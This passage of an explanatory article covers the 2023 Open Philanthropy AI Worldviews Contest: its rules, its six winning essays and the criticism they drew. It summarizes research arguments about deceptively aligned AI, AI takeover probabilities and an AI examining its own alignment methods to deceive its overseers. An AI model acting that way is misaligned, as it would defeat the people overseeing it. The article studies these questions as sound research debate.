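# Reception and criticism of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest results

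## What did the contest ask for, and which essays won?

The Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest was a 2023 essay competition in which Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, paid outsiders to challenge its views on artificial intelligence. It offered $225,000 for essays on when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive and how likely it is to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. It received 135 submissions and named six winners. Many readers objected to the choice of winners, and their objections depend on the contest rules, the judges' prior beliefs and the six essays' claims.

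### The funder and the forums

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017), and changed its name to Coefficient Giving on November 18, 2025. In its press release on the change, Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had directed more than $4 billion since 2014. The Chronicle of Philanthropy lists AI safety and the effective altruism (EA) community among the causes that money supported. EA is a movement of people who try to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good.

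To decide how much to spend on AI risk, a funder needs some view of how large the risk is and how soon it might arrive. If Open Philanthropy came to believe that AGI was a century away or that the danger was tiny, it would have reason to move money to its other causes, and the research groups that depend on its grants would have less funding and few other places to seek it. In its November 2025 newsletter, Open Philanthropy (2025) was still directing readers to an argument by two of its executives that AI safety and security need more philanthropic funders.

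Most of the public argument about the contest took place on the EA Forum and LessWrong. The EA Forum is the effective altruism movement's discussion site. LessWrong is a community blog about reasoning that hosts much of the debate on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend). Open Philanthropy encouraged entrants to post their essays on one or both sites but did not require it. As a result, some of the winning essays had drawn many objections in their comments before the judges decided, and the public may not have been able to see all 135 entries.

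The sequence of events was short:

- September 23, 2022: Beckstead and colleagues (2022), in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, open a similar but richer contest for the Future Fund, a grantmaker with money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX goes bankrupt in November.
- November 21, 2022: Jason Schukraft (2022), in *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, promises a replacement. Open Philanthropy does not want the work people have already put into Future Fund entries to go to waste.
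- March 10, 2023: Schukraft and Favaloro (2023), in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, launch it. Essays first published on or after September 23, 2022 are eligible.
- May 31, 2023: entries close.
- August 2023: Open Philanthropy makes the $225,000 award, by the date in Good Ventures' *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023).
- September 29, 2023: Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, makes the results public.

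### The two questions

Each essay had to address exactly one of two questions. The first was how likely it is that someone develops AGI by January 1, 2043. The second was how likely it is that, if AGI arrives by 2070, humanity loses control of an AGI system and suffers an existential catastrophe as a result.

Open Philanthropy used "AGI" to mean roughly AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable work at or below the cost of a human. It acknowledged that the concept is hard to define and welcomed essays on related ideas such as "transformative AI", because its underlying interest was in the threat from advanced AI systems, whatever they are called. The first question concerns timelines, the field's term for estimates of when AGI will be developed.

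The second question is conditional on AGI arriving before 2070, so a person could think that unlikely and still give a high probability of catastrophe. Mitchell Reynolds pointed out in a comment on the launch post that the question has a deadline for AGI but none for the catastrophe. In replies to commenters, Schukraft said entrants could stick to recognizable disasters such as extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilization or a dystopia, and could write about humanity losing control to a population of AGIs instead of a single one.

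Open Philanthropy also published its judges' credences (the probabilities they gave to each claim). These ranged from about 10% to about 45% for AGI by 2043, and from about 5% to about 50% for existential catastrophe, given AGI by 2070. The most worried panelist thought catastrophe about ten times as likely as the least worried one did, so an essay that challenged the first panelist's view might have told the second nothing new.

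Entrants did not know which judge held which number. Open Philanthropy kept the panel anonymous so that nobody could tailor an essay to one judge's beliefs. It disclosed only that the judges came from both its global health and wellbeing team and its longtermism team, which works on the far future, and that the judges' views were broadly represented by Open Philanthropy's published AI research.

### How an essay could win

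Open Philanthropy promised to pick the essays that did most to inform the panel's thinking, and it listed three ways to do that. An essay could move a panelist's central estimate. It could change the shape of the probability distribution around that estimate without moving it, for instance by persuading a judge that the risk is probably either very small or very large, which might call for a different strategy. Or it could clarify a concept or identify a crux (a point that a disagreement depends on) without changing anyone's probabilities, and so make it clearer what to research next.

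The scoring favored essays that changed judges' minds. Under Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Official Rules*, judges gave each essay between 0 and 10 points on each of two criteria. The first, weighted at 67%, was how far the essay uncovered considerations that changed a judge's beliefs about the probability of AGI by 2043 or the threat from AGI. The second, weighted at 33%, was how far it clarified the concepts that ought to inform such beliefs. An essay with full marks for clarity and none for changing beliefs would therefore score 3.3 out of 10, and the reverse would score 6.7, so winning on clarity alone was possible but difficult. Essays could earn as much for raising a judge's estimates as for lowering them.

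Judging took place in three rounds. First, one or two judges read every submission blind to weed out entries that were not in good faith, including essays that were plagiarized, were machine-written or did not engage critically with the academic literature. Between one and four judges then chose at least 24 finalists, and between one and eight picked the winners. Open Philanthropy specified blind grading only for the first round. It set no upper word limit but warned that essays over 5,000 words would be harder to engage with and that judges might mark long ones down. All the judges were Open Philanthropy employees or contractors, a choice that some readers disputed within days of the launch.

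### The six winners

The two first prizes were worth $50,000 each. One went to Halperin, Mazlish and Chow (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, who argued that financial markets are not expecting advanced AI in the next 30 years, so either it is a long way off or the markets are badly wrong. The initials stand for the efficient market hypothesis, the claim that market prices already reflect the available information. The argument runs through real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. People who expect to be far richer soon, or dead, have little reason to save, and when people save less, borrowers must pay more. Halperin and colleagues used a standard equation for this:

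r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is how heavily people discount the future (including for the chance of dying), g is the economy's growth rate, and σ is how much people want to even out consumption over time. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 30% a year would lift real rates from 3% to 31%. The actual 30-year US real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022. They called this the best existing "outside view" evidence on timelines, but said forecasters should use other models too.

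*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) won the other first prize. The "sharp left turn" is a hypothesized sudden jump in an AI's capabilities that its alignment training does not survive. People who expect one often point to humans, whose abilities grew very quickly by evolutionary standards. Pope argues that this growth had a cause that AI development lacks. For most of natural history, nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died. Once humans could pass on learning through culture, knowledge accumulated about 100,000 times faster than through evolution, by Pope's rough estimate, even if only a ten-thousandth of each generation's learning survived. AI developers don't run billions of steps of learning and then throw away the result, so they have no such bottleneck to remove. Pope did not rule out a fast takeoff by other means, such as AI systems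 doing AI research.

Second prizes were $37,500. One went to Wheaton's *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, which considered whether an AI might behave well in training to protect different goals of its own. Wheaton put the chance of this arising by default in transformative AI below 1%, arguing that the necessary conditions are unlikely to develop in the order that would make it dangerous. A deceptive model needs goals that extend beyond the current training episode, and it must also understand what its trainers want and know that it is in training. Wheaton expected a model to learn the trainers' aims early, from the text it is first trained on, and to develop long-term goals much later. Training would then direct the model toward the aims it already understood. The estimate does not cover models that pursue reward directly and exploit loopholes to get it, which Wheaton agreed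 could be dangerous.

The second of these prizes went to *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023), which tries to estimate starting probabilities from history. Freitas-Groff gathered "reference classes", sets of past events that superhuman AGI might resemble, such as the arrival of humans among other large animals, earlier threatening inventions and product recalls. Freitas-Groff argues that this record justifies concern about AGI but mostly does not support a probability of doom above 50%. The average probability of human extinction by 2070 ranged from about 0.03% to 4%, depending on how one combines the classes. The expected share of humanity's current resources that AGI would come to control was much higher, at 16% to 26%. Freitas-Groff placed existential risk, which includes permanent disempowerment, between those two ranges.

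Michael Cohen won a third prize, worth $25,000, for arguing that an advanced AI trained to imitate humans would very likely not kill everyone. He later revised the essay with Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind, and a journal published it as *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025). They argued that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did, so an AI that did both would be a terrible imitation of a human. They spent most of the paper rebutting six arguments for the opposite view. They limited their conclusion to imitators and wrote that other kinds of AI do warrant concern.

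The last winner, Bates's *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, began as an entry for the Future Fund's prize. Bates argued that people overestimate the risk because they handle their own uncertainty badly, and put the best estimate of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6%, below the lowest credence on Open Philanthropy's panel. The model treats catastrophe as a chain of steps that must all happen. If even one step is very improbable, so is catastrophe, however likely the other steps are. Uncertainty about the steps therefore produces many low-risk worlds and few high-risk ones. Bates surveyed 42 people about each step. Multiplying their average answers gives 18.7%, but carrying the full spread of answers through the model gives 1.6% and makes it more likely than not that the true risk is under 3%. As Bates acknowledged, this result holds only if AI risk has that chain-like structure, and a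 1.6% chance of such a disaster is still not negligible.

### The extra award and the caveats

On the same day, Open Philanthropy gave $75,000, separate from the contest prizes, to the Forecasting Research Institute for its report on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). In the tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts) estimated the chances of various global catastrophes and tried to persuade one another. Open Philanthropy had not funded the tournament, though in December 2022 it recommended $6.3 million over three years for the institute's later research. Schukraft called the tournament's results "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview", which by implication ranks them above all six winning essays.

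Schukraft cautioned that the judges did not endorse every argument and conclusion in the winning essays, and often found some of an essay's arguments much more compelling than others. They liked some entries for the clarity of their arguments even though they rejected the conclusions, because clear arguments are easier for others to engage with. Schukraft could "easily imagine" a different panel reasonably choosing different winners, and asked researchers not to read the list as a guide to what Open Philanthropy wanted to fund. The announcement included no scores, and Schukraft did not say which of the six had changed a judge's beliefs, in which direction or by how much, although two-thirds of the marks had depended on this.

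## Did the winners lean towards low risk, and what did that show?

The critics were right that none of the six winning essays argued that AGI would come sooner, or be more dangerous, than Open Philanthropy's judges already believed. But most of the essays made much narrower claims than "the risk is low", and a reader could accept all of them except Bates's and still be very worried.

### Which way each essay pointed

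| Winner | Main conclusion | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Halperin and colleagues | Either AGI is a long way off or markets are badly wrong | Later AGI, for readers who trust markets |
| Pope | Human evolution gives no reason to expect a sharp left turn | Lower risk, for readers who relied on that argument |
| Wheaton | Deceptive alignment is unlikely to arise by default | Lower risk from one kind of failure |
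| Freitas-Groff | History justifies concern, but mostly not a probability of doom above 50% | Depends on the reader's starting view |
| Cohen | An AI trained to imitate humans would very likely not kill everyone | Lower risk from one training method |
| Bates | The best estimate of catastrophe is about 1.6% | Lower risk overall |

Only Bates gave an overall probability of catastrophe lower than every judge's. Only Halperin and colleagues wrote about timelines, which disappointed Ted Sanders, an entrant who had expected three winners on each question. Someone who is confident that investors have misjudged AI can accept every step of Halperin and colleagues' argument and still expect AGI within ten years. But they presented it as evidence for long timelines, so it counts as skeptical.

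Pope's essay leans further towards low risk than its title suggests, because it rejects one argument for danger and also plays down two others. In a comment under Schukraft's announcement, Pope explained that the second half considers two ways AI systems might suddenly become more capable, neither a direct result of the standard training procedure, and argues that developers could manage both.

Freitas-Groff's essay is the hardest to classify as leaning towards low or high risk. It argued against estimates above 50%, but the most worried judge was at about 50%, so that argument need not have changed any judge's estimate. The essay's rough range for existential risk was well below 50% but extended above 5%, so it could have given the most worried judge a reason to lower their estimate and the least worried judge a reason to raise theirs.

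The separate $75,000 award, like the prizes, went to research that suggested lower risk. The superforecasters in the XPT thought fast AI progress and AI catastrophe were much less likely than Open Philanthropy's staff did. None of the $300,000 that Open Philanthropy awarded in total went to work arguing that its judges underestimated the risk.

### The entries that lost

People did submit such work. Muireall, a commenter who had also entered, picked out Marius Hobbhahn's *Disagreements with Bio Anchors that lead to shorter timelines* as a highlight that had drawn little discussion. "Bio anchors" refers to a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. It estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, partly from comparisons with brains and evolution, and gave a median arrival date of about 2050. Hobbhahn argued that anyone whose timelines depended on the report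 should shorten them. His entry directly challenged Open Philanthropy's own published research, in the opposite direction from the winners.

The EA Forum's topic page for the contest lists 19 posts besides Open Philanthropy's own notices. Judging by titles alone, five argue that AGI is more dangerous or more urgent than people think, four argue that it is less dangerous or further off, and the position of the other ten is unclear. Two of the first five are by Greg Colbourn, who later campaigned in the comments for Open Philanthropy to take the risk more seriously. In *P(doom|AGI) is high*, Colbourn asked readers to assume that whatever can go wrong with alignment will go wrong. Colbourn listed four major unsolved parts of the problem and pointed out that an approach that helps with one or two leaves the others unsolved.

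Another losing entry, *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, put the chance of catastrophe from loss of control at about 6%, close to the panel's lowest figure. It estimated another 6% from AGI-related disasters that involve no loss of control, such as AI making other existential risks worse. The contest question excluded such disasters, so the entry challenged the funder's framing of the question more than its probability estimate.

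Some skeptical entries also lost, so a reassuring conclusion was not enough to win. Sanders's entry put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 below 1%, less than a tenth of the lowest credence on the panel. It drew 92 comments but won nothing. Geoffrey Miller's entry, which argued that a moral backlash would probably slow AGI down, also won nothing, although it has the highest score of any entry on the *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* page, at 145 points.

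The same page gives some idea of how other readers received the pessimistic entries. Max H's *Without a trajectory change, the development of AGI is likely to go badly* has 1 point and no comments. *Pessimism about AI Safety* has 5 points and *P(doom|AGI) is high* has 13, although Colbourn's companion post on the urgency of the problem has 68. EA Forum readers aren't complacent about AI, yet they mostly passed these essays over too. Votes are a poor measure of quality, though, and many readers may have agreed with the essays but found nothing new in them. The page also covers only a small part of the 135 submissions and one of the six winners, so it doesn't show how many strong pessimistic entries the judges had to choose from.

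### "Crunch time"

The winning entries suggested that Open Philanthropy was now less worried about AI. About an hour after the results went up on the EA Forum, Chris Leong asked by how much, in what became the post's most upvoted comment.

Schukraft replied the same day that Open Philanthropy had no single view on these matters, and that even the employees who served as judges had not, as a group, changed their views "a ton". Schukraft also said that the contest had sought the best challenges to Open Philanthropy's worldview, so it should not be "too surprising" that the winners were more skeptical of AI risk than the funder was. In a separate discussion of hiring, Schukraft repeated that Open Philanthropy had no house view on AI timelines or the probability of doom.

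Essays could win without changing beliefs much, even though changing beliefs counted for two-thirds of the contest's weighting. Judges had to award six prizes however persuasive the entries were, and one judge may have changed their views considerably while the panel as a whole did not.

Some readers found the reply reassuring but badly placed. One of them, apparently Colbourn, asked Schukraft to put a similar statement at the top of the announcement, saying that without it Open Philanthropy seemed to be "updating away from the problem being urgent" just when the world had reached "crunch time". The commenter was "really quite upset about this". Another reader had the same impression but assumed it was only "unfortunate optics".

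Schukraft's explanation of the lean is weaker than it first looks. Open Philanthropy was more worried about AI than most of the world, but it did not hold the most worried view on every question. All its judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 below 50%, so a good argument for early AGI would have challenged them all. A judge who put the chance of catastrophe at 5% could lower that estimate by at most five percentage points but raise it by up to 95.

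A better defense is that the skeptical essays did well because they offered something new. Staff who fund work on AI risk have heard the case for it many times, and even a sound argument changes few minds when people have already taken it into account. In a comment on Schukraft and Favaloro's launch post, Schukraft had predicted that most submissions would come from people who shared the staff's basic worldview, and hoped the contest would be a small push against groupthink. Hobbhahn's essay shows that new arguments could also support the case for AI risk, though perhaps the judges had already heard those too.

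### Would readers defer to the winners?

Zach Stein-Perlman worried instead about how the results would influence people outside Open Philanthropy. Having read three or four of the winners without much depth, Stein-Perlman thought Bates's essay was "methodologically doomed" and the market and reference-class essays were very weak evidence even if they were basically right. This would not normally have been worth a comment, but Open Philanthropy had high status, so people might defer to its judgment and put the essays on reading lists despite the caveats.

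A commenter, zchuang, answered that this was a complaint about the EA community deferring too much. Open Philanthropy, zchuang said, had asked for criticism of its views, followed through by its own admittedly subjective standards, and warned readers not to treat the list as a statement of its tastes. Stein-Perlman replied that the point had nothing to do with EA's habits. Prizes are ordinarily a sign that a post deserves attention, and busy readers can reasonably use them that way, but Stein-Perlman was offering a reason to give this one less weight than usual.

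Stein-Perlman has the stronger argument here, since readers can pay attention to a prize without deferring to it too much, and a list of winners easily circulates without its caveats. Two of the three works Stein-Perlman recommended instead, the bio anchors report and Tom Davidson's report on how fast AI might take off, were part of the published research that broadly represented the panel's views. Readers who followed this advice would have learned about Open Philanthropy's worldview from its own research but missed the challenges to it.

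### The complaint returns in 2025

The winners' lean towards low risk came up again more than two years later, in the discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2025). Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies AI alignment, and is well known for expecting advanced AI to kill everyone. In the post, he accuses Open Philanthropy of promoting two bad beliefs and basing its funding on them: that AGI was probably more than 30 years away, and that the chance of ruin was under 10%. He asks insiders for contrary evidence from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

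Schukraft's point about having no house view would not have satisfied Yudkowsky, who recalled Open Philanthropy staff saying in person that MIRI's funding would depend on the outlook represented by two reports. One was by Cotra, and the other was by Joe Carlsmith, also of Open Philanthropy, who put the risk from power-seeking AI at about 5%. In Yudkowsky's view, internal dissent matters only if the dissenters ever control the money.

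Yudkowsky suspected that the superforecasters had picked up on what Open Philanthropy wanted to hear. Another commenter called this suspicion "wild" because the forecasters had disagreed so sharply with Open Philanthropy. Cotra's report had predicted a $1 billion training run by 2025. In 2022, the superforecasters expected the largest runs to cost $35 million in 2024 and $300 million in 2050. Forecasters trying to please Open Philanthropy would have predicted much faster progress.

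Yudkowsky replied that disagreement can be a way of pleasing people, and gave the 2023 contest as an example. He said Open Philanthropy had asked for challenges and then "predictably awarded all of the money" to arguments for longer timelines and lower risk, although he thought reality lay in the other direction. He called these "two Stalins" critiques, after a joke about criticizing a dictator safely by complaining that the country needs two Stalins. The complaint sounds like dissent but is safe because it asks for more of what the ruler already wants.

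"All of the money" slightly overstates the result. No prize went to an essay arguing that AGI would come sooner or be more dangerous, but Cohen and Freitas-Groff both wrote that concern about AGI is warranted. "Predictably" is harder to check. A public prediction from before September 2023 would have been strong evidence, but Yudkowsky did not describe the result as obvious in advance until two years after it was announced.

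Schukraft and Yudkowsky agree about which way the essays lean. They disagree about where Open Philanthropy stood. If it was more worried than the evidence warranted, or even just more worried than most informed people, a skeptical essay is a challenge. If it was already too complacent, the same essay is flattery. The panel's published credences give each of them something. Nobody on the panel thought AGI more likely than not by 2043, which fits Yudkowsky's picture of long timelines. But the top credence on catastrophe, about 50%, is five times the level that Yudkowsky says Open Philanthropy stayed under. (Those credences date from March 2023, a few months after his cutoff.)

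The replies were mostly about what the staff had believed and funded. One commenter wrote that many of them put the risk above 10% and expected AGI within 30 years, and that most of the AI safety money was aimed at scenarios of that kind, partly because staff thought they could do more good there. Another quoted Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, who wrote in late 2022 that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of AI takeover under 10% or over 90%. The philosopher William MacAskill replied to Yudkowsky on the EA Forum that he had the impression people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than the forecast in Cotra's report. Toby Ord answered the part of the charge aimed at Oxford by sharing the results of a 2017 exercise in which eight people at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute plotted their timelines, with a middle estimate of 2034.

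These are mostly recollections, but they come from several people and agree with the panel's published range. They count against the idea that everyone at Open Philanthropy was relaxed about AI, and so against the idea that every skeptical essay flattered its views.

They count less against a milder version of the charge. Owen Cotton-Barratt thought that Yudkowsky overstated things but had the direction right, and regarded the Cotra and Carlsmith reports as earnest attempts to work out the truth in public. Yudkowsky accepted that the staff were earnest. On this account, Open Philanthropy had not recognized how hard it is to hold beliefs about AI that are not influenced by "what plays well with our funders and friends". A panel could lean towards respectable conclusions in this way without anyone on it intending to. But there is also pressure in the opposite direction, because people whose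 job is to make grants to reduce AI risk have a professional interest in the risk being large, and may not welcome an essay showing that it is tiny.

### How much can six results in one direction prove?

A worked example, which none of the commenters offered, helps here. Suppose a judge puts the chance of catastrophe at 15% and knows that, after reading an essay, they will end at either 7% or 35%. The average of those two outcomes, weighted by how likely each is, has to be 15%. Otherwise the judge would expect to move in a particular direction, and should have moved already. If q is the chance of ending at 7%, then:

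7q + 35(1 − q) = 15

This gives q = 20/28, or about 71%. An unbiased judge with a low starting probability should therefore expect most essays to lower it a little and a few to raise it a lot. If six essays shift the judge's probability independently, the chance that all six lower it is about 0.71 to the sixth power, or 13%. If upward and downward shifts were equally likely, that chance would be under 2%.

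The lean is still some evidence of bias, even though an unbiased panel would have a 13% chance of producing it. A panel that always chose skeptical essays would be about seven and a half times as likely to produce this result. A reader who initially thought there was a 20% chance of such bias should raise that to about 65%.

But the six results were not independent, because the same small group of people chose them all from the same pool in the same few months. If the results were perfectly correlated, the chance of six downward results would be the same as the chance of one, 71%, and the reader's suspicion would rise only from 20% to 26%. The right figure is presumably somewhere between that and the figure for independent results.

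In the example, the winners are also a random sample of essays, but the judges picked the real winners largely for how much they changed beliefs. That makes the result look worse for the panel, because an upward shift in the example is 20 points and a downward one is only 8, so judges who reward large shifts should give upward essays more than their share of the prizes. With 135 entries, one might expect at least one upward essay to win. But a third of the marks were for clarity, and by Schukraft's account the winners had not moved the judges much in either direction, so an essay that left a judge at exactly 15% could still have won.

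So the lean is some evidence that the panel resisted alarming conclusions, but a panel that had heard the alarming arguments before and found nothing new in these entries would also have leaned this way. An outsider would need the unpublished scores, or at least the losing finalists' arguments, to tell which explanation is right.

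## How well did the winning essays stand up to criticism?

Readers could check the essays' arguments, though not the judges' scores. They objected most to the two first-prize winners, by Halperin and colleagues and by Pope, and to Bates's essay on uncertainty. All three have serious problems, most of which critics had pointed out by the end of 2023. These problems don't make the prizes a mistake, because an essay with a wrong answer can still be worth reading if it clarifies the question.

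### Do low interest rates mean that AGI is far off?

Halperin and colleagues had argued that if investors expected AGI, they would save less and so push up long-term real interest rates, which were low in 2022. The researchers added that if investors were wrong about AGI, anyone who bet against them could share in $1 trillion or more from US Treasury bonds alone.

"AGI and the EMH" supports its link between growth and real interest rates with data from inflation-linked bonds in four countries, where higher real rates tended to come before faster growth. It acknowledges that the data points overlap and that the pattern does not prove cause. Its evidence for a link between extinction risk and rates is only indirect, such as a study in Malawi, where people saved more after a new AIDS therapy raised their life expectancy.

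The best-known rebuttal was already public when the judges met. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a blog about AI, argued that investors had not considered AGI and rejected it. In Mowshowitz (2023), *On AI and Interest Rates*, he pointed out that stock prices did not peak until February 20, 2020, when Covid was already spreading. The few investors who took AGI seriously had better trades available, such as buying shares in AI companies, so they had little reason to push rates up. Mowshowitz expected prices to lag behind events at every step. (He had, as it happens, taken out a 30-year mortgage at 2.5% in 2021, mostly for other reasons, and had made more from it than from all his other income since. So the essay's advice to borrow cheaply was rather good.)

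Jakob (2023), in *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines*, tried to show that the argument fails even on its own assumptions. If an asset pays out only after AGI arrives, its owner will by then be dead or so rich that the money is worth almost nothing to them. Nobody should therefore buy the asset the day before AGI arrives, or the day before that, and so on back to the present. Informed investors could spend more instead, but Jakob thought it would take tens of millions of people doing so to move global rates. On this view, interest rates reflect the expectations of well-off consumers more than the judgment of the best-informed traders. Carl, a commenter on Jakob's post, replied that people who expected AGI were already getting rich from Nvidia shares. He agreed that interest rates were a bad indicator, but said that anyone who talked to investors could tell that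 most did not expect AGI soon.

Daniel Eth made a similar point when he complained about the prize in the comments under Schukraft's announcement. He argued that if investors had been expecting AGI, AI shares would have been far more expensive and analysts would at least sometimes have mentioned the possibility. Eth found this "unbelievably obvious" and wondered whether the judges had ever thought otherwise.

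Ted Sanders thought "refuted" was too strong a word for what the critics had done. People with a lot of money at stake did not expect AGI, which is some evidence against it even if they might be wrong. Sanders also pointed to AI companies, which are better informed. A company with a 10% chance of capturing 10% of the value from AI that doubles the world economy for ten years has a chance worth about $10 trillion. Yet in 2023 investment and hiring were "nowhere near that scale", and Google had more people working on ads than on AGI.

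It was reasonable in 2023 to treat low spending by insiders as evidence against AGI, but by the same reasoning, their high spending now is evidence for it. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that five technology companies may spend as much as $828 billion on infrastructure in 2026. At that rate they would spend $10 trillion in about twelve years. The insiders may be wrong, and fear of this helped cause the fall in share prices that Quiroz-Gutierrez describes.

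Matthew Barnett's objection is more damaging than any of these. Barnett agreed that investors were not expecting AGI and saw value in testing even an obvious theory by its precise predictions, but he doubted this prediction. News of AGI might make people save more, because they hope to live longer or fear being left behind by richer people, and interest rates would then fall. Another commenter, Linch, saw that if Barnett is right, investors could fully expect AGI while rates stay low, so there is no need to choose between distant AGI and mistaken markets. Mowshowitz accepted that choice and picked mistaken markets.

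Another objection to the same step is that AI might invent goods so attractive that extra money stays valuable even to the rich. Someone replying under *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* granted that this weakens the inference, but still guessed that most investors who foresaw an AI boom would expect extra money to matter less to them. Low rates would then still be some evidence that investors did not foresee one.

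Economists have since taken up Barnett's question, and they disagree about whether AI would raise or lower interest rates. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Maresca (2025) modeled a world in which AI redirects wages to whoever controls the AI, according to how wealthy they already are, and found that interest rates rise substantially before this happens. A year later, Maresca built a model with the opposite result. In that model, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the risk-free interest rate falls to near zero, according to Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026).

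Evidence from bond markets also fits the essay poorly. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined US bond yields around 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that led forecasters to expect AGI sooner. Under a standard model like the one behind the essay, this would mean that a typical release lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. Either would be a strange response to good news about AI progress. Andrews and Farboodi list other explanations, including Maresca's, and say their data cannot decide between them. By contrast, Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed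 AI*, found that yields rose after the release of models that anyone can download.

Over the longer run, rates have risen, as people who bet against the market in 2023 would have hoped. The 30-year US real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022 and 2.75% in March 2026. If nothing else had changed, the essay's equation (with σ at 1) would imply a little over one percentage point of extra growth a year, enough for a good decade but not for explosive growth. But much else had changed. Strategists at the bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, and about 70% of that fifth to expected productivity gains, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). By those estimates, the channel the essay describes explains about 14% of that rise.

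Some of the rest may come from AI companies' borrowing. Newsroom America's *AI Bond Boom Lifts US Treasury Yields, AMRO Analysis Finds* (2026) describes a study of 14 bond issues by large technology companies, in which real yields rose about 0.03 percentage points more on announcement days than on other days. In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, Brooks (2026) blames government deficits instead, because long-term yields barely moved when AI shares fell sharply in early November.

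Halperin stands by the argument. In the Mercatus Center podcast interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), he said that interest rates were the highest in 20 to 25 years but far below what investors would demand if they expected 30% growth. He added that it would be hard to infer 5% growth from rates. The argument is therefore quite narrow for a contest about AGI, because rates might show that investors expect explosive growth but would hardly reflect AGI that raised growth to 5%.

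The essay gives weak evidence as a forecast, but it has done better as research than its critics expected because it made a prediction precise enough for economists to test and debate three years later.

### Did culture explain humanity's leap?

After the results came out, Mowshowitz set up six prediction markets on Manifold, one for each winning essay, to decide what to read next. Users bet on whether he would later think reviewing each essay had been a good use of his time. They favored Pope's, so he reviewed it. He said he did not expect to review the other four unless he got unexpectedly good feedback.

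Pope argued that humanity's sudden advance came from culture, and that AI development has no similar jump ahead. Pope wrote that a developer could get a sharp left turn for the reasons humans did only by building a second learning process inside the first with no reference to human values, giving it billions of times more optimization power, and letting it run unsupervised. Pope concluded that people should stop citing evolution when they forecast AI progress.

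Max H, another entrant, thought this did not address the actual claim. The sharp left turn is supposed to happen to systems at or above human level, which can reflect on their own training and deceive people. Even a small, gradual improvement in that range might let an AI outwit its overseers. Pope found the criticism confusing and pointed to the essay's second half, on how developers could manage rapid gains at that level. Max H replied that the second half was the unsupported part, because Pope had not considered an AI that could examine the alignment methods applied to it and find the bugs.

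The main objection in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (Mowshowitz, 2023) is about evidence in general. If civilization had developed steadily over millions of years and humans consciously pursued genetic fitness, we would surely find that reassuring about AI, so the history we did get must be at least slightly worrying. Mowshowitz also thought that AI systems helping to build better AI systems looked a lot like humans teaching other humans, which was the mechanism Pope had described.

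Pope replied that the review "greatly misunderstands" the essay. Pope said the three conditions applied only to a jump with the same causes as the human one, and that a fast takeoff is not a sharp left turn unless alignment also fails. Pope also used probabilities to argue that the human jump is not evidence for or against a general tendency towards sharp left turns. People who cite evolution think the jump was almost certain if such a tendency exists and very unlikely otherwise, but Pope thinks it was almost certain either way because culture would have caused it.

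The mathematics is right, but the result depends on how sure one is that culture explains the jump. Let c be the probability that the jump would have happened without any general tendency. Seeing the jump multiplies the odds of a general tendency by 1/c. For someone who starts at 20%, a c of 0.9 raises the probability only to about 22%, while a c of 0.3 raises it to about 45%. Pope's claim of "no evidence" holds only if c is almost exactly 1, so "little evidence" would have been easier to defend.

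Another critic, who wrote a full response because the prize had made the essay so visible, attacked this certainty. Animals already pass on information outside their genes, through imitation, hormones, symbiotic microbes and even beaver dams. Monkeys have large numbers of mirror neurons, which fire both when they act and when they watch another animal do the same thing. The critic asked why, if passing on learning was so valuable and other species could already do it, they hadn't made more use of it. Perhaps what mattered was the start of cultural evolution itself, a second search process that might have depended on stumbling across one lucky idea, which would make sudden jumps look more likely. A commenter defended Pope on the grounds that these older channels are far weaker than speech, and that animals may copy a behavior without building on it. This seems a fair answer to the beaver dams,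 but nobody in the exchange could establish what did happen to humans.

One LessWrong reader asked whether the long chains of reasoning that more recent AI systems produce before they answer now resemble the inner learning process in Pope's three conditions. Another replied that developers can train a model on the contents of its reasoning, whereas evolution could not write an animal's experiences into its genes.

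Pope's essay was most useful to readers who expected a sharp left turn because of human history, and it gave them a good reason to expect it less. It was much less useful to readers like Max H, whose worry about systems that can reflect on their own training doesn't depend on a comparison with evolution.

### Averaging the risk away

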